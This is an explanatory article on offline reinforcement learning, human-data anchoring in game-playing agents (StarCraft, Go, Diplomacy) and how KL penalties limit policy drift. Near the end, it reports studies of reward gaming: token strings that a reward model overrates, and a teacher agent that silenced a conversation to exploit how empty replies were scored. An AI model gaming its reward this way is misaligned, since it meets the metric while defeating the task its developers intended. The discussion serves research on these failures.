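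Penalties for leaving the data need not prevent this. If each driver made half the trips, the coverage coefficient is 2 for the stitched route and for each driver's own route. For all three routes, the KL penalty is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, at each of the two choices.

However, these calculations treat the bridge as one state, regardless of how the driver got there. No driver in the record took the first fast road and then the second, so if the state includes the road already taken, a support constraint or a KL penalty would rule out the stitched route, just as it would the untried drug combination. So whether pessimism permits stitching can depend on how much of the past the policy's inputs contain.

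The stitched route is faster than either driver's. If nobody in town knows both fast roads, it is also faster than any route people take, even though someone already drives each part of it. Abreu and colleagues describe a similar possibility for knowledge. One expert might know which city a person was born in, and another might know which country that city is in. A model that learned from both could name the country of birth when neither expert could.

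Real trajectories seldom share an exact state, as they do at the bridge. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) distinguishes exact stitching, where two trajectories share a state, from generalized stitching, where they don't and the learner must recognize that two different states are similar enough to connect. In one of the paper's tests, an agent learned to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of a board, then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which required two familiar moves in a row.

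Performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes increased. One reason is that familiar actions can still lead to arrangements the agent never encountered in training, such as when it moves some boxes onward and leaves others halfway. Using larger neural networks improved stitching much more than changing whether the agent learned from the next state's estimated value, as in the driving example, or from complete outcomes. These agents gathered their own experience, so the experiments tested stitching in general, not offline learning from people.

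### Large gains on scripted data, small ones on human data

Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with conservative Q-learning on simulated robot tasks. A program demonstrated three tasks for a robot arm, and people demonstrated four for a robot hand. The table gives success rates in percent. The noisy data include failed attempts by a less reliable version of the program, but the total amount of data is the same.

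| Task | Source of data | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-grasp | Program | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close-open-grasp | Program | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick-place-open-grasp | Program | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Hammer | People | 71.0 | 78.1 | not tested |
| Door | People | 86.3 | 79.1 | not tested |
| Pen | People | 73.0 | 74.1 | not tested |
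| Relocate | People | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

Offline RL did much better than cloning on the scripted tasks, and most of the gain came with the noisy data. On open-grasp, offline RL rose from 51.9 percent with expert data to 92.4 percent with noisy data. Failed attempts show which actions lead to trouble and sometimes how to recover, while smooth successes show little of this. On the human demonstrations, every difference was within the margins of error. The offline RL results also required careful tuning, without which conservative Q-learning did worse than cloning on hammer, door and pen.

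Beating a clone is also easier than beating the demonstrator. A clone's small errors lead it to states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger errors, so it often does worse than the person it copies. Offline RL can beat cloning by a wide margin and still do worse than the average demonstrator.

Human data may be harder to learn from for reasons that don't show up in scripted data. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) suggests that people vary their strategies but follow narrow, smooth paths when carrying them out, and that their next action depends on what they were doing before. Older scripted datasets get their variety mostly from random noise added to actions, so they show what happens after many small deviations.

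To study the difference, Park and Levine built programs that imitate these human traits. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely, even with unlimited new demonstrations. Policies that committed to 25 actions at once did much better. Cloning doesn't penalize rare actions, so pessimism can't explain the failure. The failure also suggests that switching between people's plans at every step may be much harder than the driving example implies.

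### Is generalization the real limit?

Offline RL might fall short because it estimates the value of actions poorly, because it fails to turn good value estimates into a good policy, or because the policy does badly in states that differ from its training data. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these causes in eight simulated environments and concluded that the value estimates were often not the main problem.

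The method used to turn value estimates into a policy can greatly affect the results. One common method clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. Another moves the policy directly toward higher-valued actions and penalizes departures from the data. On a simulated walker, with the same value-learning method, weighted cloning scored 99 on average and the direct method scored 191. Weighted cloning can produce only recorded actions and blends of them, while the direct method can go somewhat beyond those.

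To study how policies trained offline generalize, Park and colleagues let them keep learning from their own experience on six tasks. They measured how far each policy's actions were from those of a near-optimal policy. As performance improved, the gap often stayed flat on states from the original dataset but shrank on states the policy itself visited. They infer that offline RL may already learn about as good a policy as it can on familiar states, and that its performance depends mostly on what it does in unfamiliar ones.

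This is a serious alternative to the idea that pessimism causes the limit. If a policy fails because it has reached an unfamiliar state, removing the penalty won't provide information about which actions work there. But the evidence is indirect. A gap that stays flat isn't necessarily small, and a policy can be far from the near-optimal one because several actions are equally good. Park and colleagues note that the measure doesn't always track performance.

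Their results also show that reducing the penalty can greatly raise or lower the score. On the walker, where the data came from policies designed to explore widely, reducing the penalty to a hundredth raised the score from 267 to 425. In a large maze with less varied data, reducing it to a tenth lowered the score from 59 to 12. More varied data helped in the maze, even when they came from less skilled behavior. With one method, the score rose from 57 to 94. Human demonstrations follow narrow paths, so they probably resemble the maze data more than the walker data, and weakening the penalty without adding data would be risky.

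### Tests on human data since 2025

The contrast between scripted and human data persists in later methods. In *MAC-v2*, Park and Levine (2026) describe a system that clones its demonstrators, samples several action sequences from the clone, and executes the one with the highest estimated value, so it improves on people only by choosing among actions they might take. On three robot tasks with data from several human operators, cloning succeeded 100, 97 and 68 percent of the time, and MAC-v2 succeeded 100, 95 and 72 percent. The four-point gain on the hardest task is well within the margins of error.

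On ten longer tasks, both methods scored 80 percent. Park and Levine found that the demonstrations for these tasks mostly followed a single pattern, which left few alternatives to choose from. The same system scored 95 percent on a group of puzzles from a benchmark with scripted data, compared with 22 percent for the best earlier method. Because the human demonstrations were mostly successful, even a clear win over cloning on the hardest robot task would have left the system below its demonstrators.

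The gain over cloning is much larger in driving. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, trained policies on recorded human driving and tested them in 1,000 simulated scenes. Conservative Q-learning succeeded in 54.4 percent of scenes and collided in 4.1 percent. The best clone, with the same network design, succeeded in 17.3 percent and collided in 31.1 percent. The gap is partly due to the weakness of the clones, and Guillen-Perez designed the reward by hand. Even the better policy was far from human level, because competent drivers collide much less often than once in every 25 nine-second stretches of traffic. The policies also received points along the route that the human driver had taken.

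Human demonstrations can also limit a policy's speed. People who record demonstrations by operating robots remotely tend to move slowly to avoid mistakes, and *VOLT* (2026) reports that a policy trained directly on such recordings is no faster than its teacher. Selecting the fastest recorded segments helps only up to the speed at which someone actually moved. *VOLT* instead labels the parts of a task that a robot can safely speed up, and leaves delicate steps such as grasping at the original pace. *π\*0.6* (2025) adds other data to the demonstrations, training a robot policy through repeated rounds of offline RL that also use human corrections and the robot's own attempts, to improve both speed and reliability.

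In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested offline RL against human players. They reconstructed 475,000 battles between people of widely varying skill, and offline RL clearly beat imitation on these data. Against people online, the largest model trained only on human battles had an estimated 41 to 58 percent chance of beating a random opponent, depending on the version of the game. That is roughly the level of an average player, while the very best players have a 74 to 90 percent chance. The online opponents may have been stronger than the players in the data, because these old versions of the game attract few casual players.

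Grigsby and colleagues then added millions of battles that their agents had played against one another, often with deliberately unusual teams. The estimated chance of winning rose to between 64 and 80 percent. The best agent ranked in the top 10 percent of active players and peaked at 31st on one global leaderboard. The added battles made the data larger and more varied, and the training method also changed, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

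Earlier agents trained on the added battles had an objective that could also favor actions outside the data. The best agent dropped that part of the objective and copied only recorded actions with above-average estimated value. It played better than the earlier agents while keeping more strictly to its data, which now went well beyond what people had done.

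## What have game-playing systems anchored to human play achieved?

Competitive games offer a fairly direct test of whether AI systems can surpass the humans they learn from, because people of every skill level play them and online rating systems can rank programs among those players. StarCraft II is especially informative because researchers have trained some agents only on human games and let others learn from new games as well.

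### Learning StarCraft from recorded games alone

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and each sees only part of the map. An agent has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, so even millions of games cover a tiny fraction of what it could do.

Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained the agents in *AlphaStar Unplugged* on 1.4 million games, or more than 30 years of play, by players in the top 22 percent of the official ranking. They ran test games to measure each agent's strength, but their rules did not allow agents to learn from those games.

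The simplest agent cloned the players' actions. A second phase of cloning, called fine-tuning, used only games won by players rated above 6200. The offline RL agents started from a clone, then used the results of the recorded games to improve on it. The last row of the table shows AlphaStar Final, an earlier agent that also learned from new games.

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1380 |
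| Behavior cloning, fine-tuned on the best games | 1485 |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 1563 |
| Imitation with tree search during play | 1578 |
| AlphaStar Final, trained online | 2968 |

These are Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into an expected chance of winning:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

By this formula, the best offline agent should beat the plain clone about 76 percent of the time and the fine-tuned clone about 63 percent.

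Fine-tuning on the best players' games worked only after training on the full dataset. A clone trained on the full dataset won 84 percent of its games against StarCraft's built-in opponent, while one trained only on games by players rated above 6000 won 65 percent. The best players' games are better to copy, but there are too few of them for the agent to generalize well. This fits the theory, in which a learner's guarantee depends on coverage and not on the demonstrators' average skill.

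The result of a recorded game is also a poor guide to how well the players played. Mathieu and colleagues note that the loser of a professional match would consistently beat the winner of a game between two weak players.

### Why repeated improvement failed

An actor-critic method makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than a "critic" estimated. The critic can estimate $V^{\pi_\beta}(s)$, the value of a state if the people in the data keep playing, or $V^{\pi}(s)$, the value if the new policy plays from there.

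Suppose an early attack always wins if the player follows it up precisely and always loses otherwise. People manage the follow-up 30 percent of the time, while a defensive opening wins half the time. An estimate based on human play values the attack at 0.3 and the defense at 0.5, so the learner chooses the defense. Once the new policy has learned the follow-up, its own value function, $V^\pi$, values the attack at close to 1. Learning $V^\pi$ therefore lets one improvement build on another.

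The data contain no games by the new policy. A learner can fit $V^{\pi_\beta}$ directly to the recorded results, but it must compute $V^\pi$ from its own estimates for later states, giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would also take. As the new policy moves away from the data, fewer recorded actions resemble its own, and errors in the estimates go uncorrected.

When Mathieu and colleagues used $V^\pi$ as the critic, the agent's win rate rose at first, then fell as the policy moved further from the recorded play. With a fixed $V^{\pi_\beta}$, the win rate stayed high. They could have stopped training the $V^\pi$ version at its peak, but they would have needed to run test games during training to find it. The stable method therefore improves on human play only once, and would miss the attack in the example.

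The same thing happened with search. The highest-rated offline agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates promising sequences of moves before each decision and estimates the value of the positions they lead to. Mathieu and colleagues trained a policy to copy the search's choices, then searched again from that policy. The second search played worse than the first, and even worse than the copying policy did without search.

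They think the search selects actions that are outside the data and have overestimated values. When they made this kind of search part of training, the policy collapsed onto a few overrated actions. This is the problem from the earlier example with 1,000 actions, but repetition makes it worse because each round starts from the errors the previous round selected.

Several well-known offline methods did no better than cloning. Q-learning never beat the built-in opponent. Four other methods that estimate the values of individual actions won 83 to 84 percent of their games, about the same as the clone. Even the successful agents used game results only to improve their choice of action type and timing, and left the choice of units and targets to the cloned policy.

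### Did the offline agents surpass their demonstrators?

Mathieu and colleagues tested their agents only against other programs and set the rating scale by giving the built-in opponent a rating of 1000, so the ratings don't directly measure how the agents compare with human players.

Agents trained purely by imitation allow an indirect comparison, though. In the earlier paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues had such agents play people on the game's official server, where they reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84 percent of players. On the scale used to compare programs, the same agents are rated 1,545, only 33 points below the best offline agent.

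Every player in the dataset had a rating above 3,500. About 22 percent of all players exceed that rating, and about 16 percent exceed 3,699. If strength against programs carries over to people, the best offline agent was probably weaker than most of its demonstrators. But it may not carry over, since a strategy that works against programs can fail against people, and vice versa.

The gap of nearly 1,400 points between this agent and AlphaStar Final doesn't measure how much pessimism hurts performance either, because AlphaStar Final used several orders of magnitude more computing power, had a separate network for each of the game's three playable races, and learned from new games. Its rating of 2968 is also imprecise, because it won practically every game against the other agents and the Elo formula gives no finite rating to an agent that never loses.

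### AlphaStar's human anchor

AlphaStar Final also had a human anchor. Vinyals and colleagues used human data in three ways:

1. They cloned 971,000 games by players in the top 22 percent, then fine-tuned the clone on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. This policy was the starting point for reinforcement learning.
2. While the agents played against one another, a KL penalty charged them whenever their action probabilities differed from the clone's.
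3. In some games, the agents earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units.

In offline learning, the penalty guards against overestimates, but an agent that plays its own games can correct those. Here the penalty is meant to keep the agent from giving up on good strategies too early. Vinyals and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so ordinary trial and error discourages aircraft before the policy learns to use them well. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in such a complex game.

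An ablation, in which the researchers added the uses of human data one at a time, supports this:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty toward the clone | 1400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1540 |

These ratings use a different scale, on which a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent is rated 418. Without human data, the agent was weaker than that opponent. Reinforcement learning without the penalty for straying from human play added only 84 points to imitation, and the penalty added another 380.

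However, the ablation used one map, one pairing of races and much shorter training than the final system. A penalty that speeds up early learning could still limit a policy's performance later, and these runs were too short to test that.

After 44 days of training, the three final agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 against people, which placed them above 99.8 percent of ranked players. The imitating agents had ranked above 84 percent. The final agents were therefore much better than the average demonstrator, even though the penalty applied throughout their training.

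AlphaStar's agents did not clearly surpass the best demonstrators. The fine-tuning data came from players rated above 6,200, higher than the ratings of two of the three agents. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, had a rating of about 6,334. The researchers also limited how fast the agents could act, so they could not win through inhuman speed. Wünsch wrote that AlphaStar's control "doesn't feel superhuman."

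AlphaStar's strategies were unconventional despite the penalty. Diego Schwimer, another professional, called its strategies and style "entirely its own" and said its play raised the question of how much of the game professionals had explored.

*Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar recipe for Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game. It cloned human play from about 840,000 games, then fine-tuned on wins by highly ranked players and finished with reinforcement learning. The smaller model won 240 of 244 games against 14 versions of other programs, but those opponents had built-in reaction delays of at least a third of a second, and Faynt had no added delay. As with *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a tournament between programs can't show how an agent compares with the people who supplied its data.

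### Go without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, warn that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used none. It started from random moves and repeated a simple loop:

1. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to choose better moves than the network would choose alone.
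3. The program plays games against itself with this search.
4. The network trains to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games.

This resembles the loop that failed in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, but AlphaGo Zero played new games in every round, which exposed overrated moves. The program also had the exact rules, so its search could compute exactly what position each move would lead to.

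After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4 games to 1 the year before. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero eventually preferred corner sequences previously unknown to human players. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis attribute the program's strength to a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge."

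AlphaGo Master complicates that explanation because it surpassed the best human players after first learning from human games. It began with supervised learning on those games, then used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Human data may have held Master back, but Master also differed from AlphaGo Zero in using handcrafted board features and fast simulated games to help evaluate positions. The result does not show the effect of a continuing penalty for departing from human play, because Master's training objective did not include one.

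Training from scratch worked in Go but failed in the StarCraft ablation, probably because an untrained program gets more usable feedback in Go. Even a game between random players ends with a winner within 722 moves, and the program can see the whole board and use its exact knowledge of the rules to look ahead. A StarCraft agent takes thousands of actions, with much of the map hidden, before the game ends in a win or loss.

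### Searching close to human moves

Search can also improve a human-trained policy without any further training. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took networks that imitate people and added tree search. At each position, the search next explores the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\tau(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n(a)+1}$$

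Here $Q$ is the estimated value of the move, $\tau$ is the human-trained policy, $N$ is the number of simulations so far, and $n(a)$ is the number that tried move $a$. The second term favors moves that people often play, and $c$ sets its strength. Jacob and colleagues explain that the share of simulations each move receives approximately maximizes expected value minus a KL penalty for departing from $\tau$. (The divergence runs from the human policy to the search's policy, the reverse of the usual direction.)

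The influence of human play weakens as the search runs more simulations. Suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent of the time, but the search estimates that A wins 50 percent of its games and B wins 60 percent. With $c=1$, B receives about 32 percent of the first 100 simulations and about 91 percent of the first 10,000. In this respect, the search is more like a learner with an uncertainty penalty than one with a fixed penalty on distance from the data.

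The researchers tested chess networks trained on online players in particular rating ranges and a Go network trained on professional games. They measured how often each system's top choice matched the human move and how often the network with search beat the network without it.

In chess, the network alone predicted 53.2 percent of moves by players rated 1900 to 1999, and adding search raised this to as much as 54.3 percent. In Go, search raised accuracy from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. These gains are small but well outside the margins of error. When the pull toward human moves was weakest, accuracy fell below that of the network alone. But most settings increased both accuracy and playing strength, and with some, the system won more than 90 percent of its games against the network alone while still predicting human moves better than the network did.

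Adding search moves a program away from pure imitation of people but makes it play more like them. This is probably because strong players look ahead, while the network alone has to pick a move without search. The chess results fit this explanation, because search improved predictions more for higher-rated players. An imitating network can therefore play worse than the people it learned from and also differently from them, and search reduces both gaps.

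These experiments don't show that the search surpassed people, because Jacob and colleagues did not test it against human players. Although the weaker chess networks can outperform the players they imitate by averaging out individual mistakes, the strongest network plays hundreds of rating points below its human players. A 90 percent win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 380 points, so a search that beats the strongest network that often might be little better than those players.

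### Diplomacy, where the other players are human

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time, and their units can support another player's attack or defense. Only one player can win outright, but success almost always requires cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

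Each player's best move therefore depends on what six other people are likely to do. Jacob and colleagues model this by assuming that every player wants a high score but pays a penalty for departing from a human-trained policy $\tau$. The resulting policy has the form

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's expected score against the other players' policies and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If an action's expected score is higher by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\lambda=0.1$ multiplies its odds relative to the alternative by about 1.2. With $\lambda=0.001$, the factor is about 500 million, so the policy takes the better action unless people almost never do.

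At $\lambda=0.1$, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitating policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With a milder penalty, $\lambda=0.001$, it scored about 5 percent more than a search with no penalty and also predicted human orders more accurately. All of these searches considered at most 30 actions per player, drawn from those most likely under the human-trained policy, so even the search with no penalty was subject to a form of support constraint.

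*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined this penalty with self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. Its model of the other players includes some who stay close to human habits and others who mostly maximize their score. Diplodocus itself usually plays with a very weak penalty, $\lambda=0.0001$. It can therefore plan for human-like play from others while being less bound by human habits itself.

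The researchers then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. An equal share of the score would be 14.3 percent. The table gives some of the results. Ranks are among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and margins are one standard error.

| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank |
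|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The "High" version of Diplodocus trained with a stronger minimum penalty than the other version. Both versions did much better than the average participant, but the top agent led the highest-ranked person by only two points, far less than the uncertainty. Two people who played only one or two games also had higher averages than either version. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of experts in this group, but that the results do not conclusively show that it outperforms the best people.

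DORA learned entirely through self-play, with no human data. The same approach had surpassed human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in this tournament DORA scored slightly less than an equal share. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee does not extend to a game with seven players who need to cooperate.

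Cooperation depends on shared conventions. Many would work equally well, but people use only a few. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to language, since agents that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not speak English. An agent that departs from human conventions may do well with copies of itself and badly with people, even if its estimates for games among copies are perfect. The human-trained policy is useful here because it contains information about the other players that more self-play can't provide.

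A system that models people only as a clone can learn to count on blunders that real people make less often. BRBot runs this risk because it learned to respond as well as possible to six copies of an imitating policy. Diplodocus assumes that people are somewhat better than the clone. Its lead over BRBot in the tournament was too small to be conclusive, but the gap was larger in games among programs, where its two versions scored 28 and 29 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent.

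Starting from human data was not enough to keep an agent compatible with people. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began with human-trained networks but had no penalty for departing from human play. It got worse at predicting people's moves as training continued, and it scored far lower than Diplodocus-High against human-like opponents.

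## How far does a KL penalty let a policy move from its starting point?

AlphaStar and Diplodocus both trained under a KL penalty that pulled them toward human play, and both became much better than the average player. A short calculation shows how far such a penalty lets a policy move from its starting point.

### A price for rare outputs

Let $y$ be whatever the policy produces, such as a move or a whole written answer, and let $r(y)$ be its reward. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is often a model that imitates people. Training maximizes

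$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the charge per nat. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The Diplomacy agents used the same formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

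The proof takes one substitution. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$, which turns the objective into

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

If the reference gives an output zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the reward. The penalty discourages other outputs that are rare under the reference, but any of them can become common if its reward is high enough relative to $\beta$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that the reference supports.

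Whether a KL penalty rules out moves that people never make depends on the direction of the divergence. The search that Jacob and colleagues studied uses the divergence from the human policy to the new one. Under that penalty, a policy could put half its probability on moves that people never make, with a divergence of only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. But it could not give zero probability to any move that people do make.

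A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, but that probability can be so low that a KL penalty effectively rules the text out. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that a reward model scored highly. A chat model gave the highest-scoring string they found a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced this string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

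### What a one-in-a-million solution costs

Suppose the reference model answers a hard question correctly once in a million attempts, so $p=10^{-6}$. The smallest KL divergence at which a policy can answer correctly with probability $q$ is

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Answering correctly half the time costs about 6.2 nats, and always answering correctly costs $\ln 10^6$, or about 13.8. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$:

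| $\beta$ | Success rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.0724 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the policy from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. The change comes near $\beta=0.072$, where the penalty for 13.8 nats of divergence equals the reward for a correct answer. A solution a thousand times rarer under the starting policy requires only 6.9 more nats, which moves the change to near $\beta=0.048$.

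More generally, a policy with a KL limit of $K$ nats can always choose from a set of outputs that the reference produces once in $e^K$ attempts. For ten nats, that is about one attempt in 22,000. If the reference reproduced the spread of human attempts exactly, a policy with that limit could always match the best attempt in 22,000, which would be far better than the average demonstrator's performance. Whether it would also beat the best demonstrator depends on how good and consistent that person is.

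The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, generates several answers to each question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that if the current success rate is $p$, the rescaled rewards for right and wrong answers differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The difference is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and 1,000 when it succeeds once in a million attempts, so the same $\beta$ restrains the policy much less on hard questions.

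In practice, the method estimates $p$ from a small group of answers. With one correct answer in a group of 16, the difference is about 4. With none, every answer gets the same score, so the policy can't learn from the group which answers to prefer. At one success in a million attempts, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a correct answer. Removing the penalty would not help at first, because the policy starts out identical to the reference. For solutions this rare, finding one may be a bigger obstacle than the KL penalty for making it more likely.

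Some methods also update the reference during training. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this periodically so that the policy can move well away from the initial model. If each update replaces the reference with the current best policy, each round multiplies the odds of success by another factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.2$, the success rate is 0.015 percent after one round and about 77 percent after three.

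### Choosing the best of several attempts

Best-of-$n$ sampling improves on the reference without further training. It draws $n$ outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers often gave its KL divergence as

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 1.4 nats for $n=10$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. If the reference has two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, even as the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the $n$ outputs are unlikely to include repeats and each has a different reward.

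Drawing 1,000 answers raises the success rate for the one-in-a-million solution to about one in a thousand. The true divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because usually all the answers are wrong and the choice among them is arbitrary. A policy that diverged by the formula's 5.9 nats on this question could answer correctly about 48 percent of the time. Best-of-$n$ would need about 650,000 draws to match that, since it can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as before.

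Beating a typical output takes far fewer draws. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ outputs beats a fresh output from the reference at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, with equality when there are no ties. With 10 draws, it wins 91 percent of the time at a KL divergence of 1.4 nats. Doing better than the average human attempt therefore takes only a small KL divergence, provided that attempts vary in quality and the reward is higher for the better ones.

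### Familiar moves in an unfamiliar game

Suppose a policy plays 40 moves, and the human model gives each of them a probability of 10 percent. None of the moves is strange, but their joint probability is $10^{-40}$. Even a trillion human games would almost certainly not include this sequence. A policy that always plays it has a KL divergence from the human model of about 2.3 nats per move, or 92 nats in total.

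A policy rewarded for any win doesn't have to play this particular game, so the KL divergence required to win every time depends on the combined probability of all the winning games. If the human model wins one game in a million against a program that always replies in the same way, 13.8 nats are enough.

The KL divergence for a whole sequence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains. The sum must not discount later steps. A limit on each step can have very different effects from a limit on the total. A limit of 2.3 nats per move allows all 40 unusual moves, while a limit of 10 nats for the whole game allows only four and keeps the rest close to what the human model would play. Four might be enough, because in the Lichess experiments better choices mattered mostly in a small share of positions.

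A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long answer. At 0.01 nats per token, the total for an answer of 10,000 tokens is 100 nats, enough for the policy to always give an answer that the reference would produce once in about $10^{43}$ attempts. Averaging over questions also obscures where a policy departs from the reference. With an average of 1 nat per question, a policy could diverge from the reference by 13.8 nats on one question in 14 and match it on the others.

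The total KL divergence also depends on how much of the past the reference model takes into account. Suppose the reference has learned perfectly from a collection of human games, 1 percent of which come from the strongest player, and predicts each move from the whole game so far. Any game is then at least 1 percent as likely under the reference as under that player's policy. A policy that plays like the strongest player therefore has a total divergence of at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, however long the game lasts. Most of the divergence comes early, because the reference gives that player's moves higher probability after enough of them have been played. A reference that predicts from only the current position can't use those earlier moves, so the divergence could be as high as 4.6 nats on every move, or 184 nats over 40 moves.

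*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports this early use of the KL budget in a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when a student, played by the reference model, replied in a more positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent used much of it early on to get both sides to stop saying anything. Once the conversation contained several empty turns, the reference model predicted more of them, so staying silent added little to the KL divergence.

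The researchers then made the conversation longer without changing the total KL budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total KL divergence. They had first tried a constant penalty per token, but it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a rewarding strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. The sharp change in the table above may explain why a good value was hard to find.

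The best policy under a total penalty can also be computed one step at a time. Let $h$ be everything produced so far, and let $V(h)$ equal the reward once the output is complete. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) works backward from there:

$$V(h)=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{V(h,a)/\beta}\big],\qquad \pi^*(a\mid h)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{V(h,a)/\beta}$$

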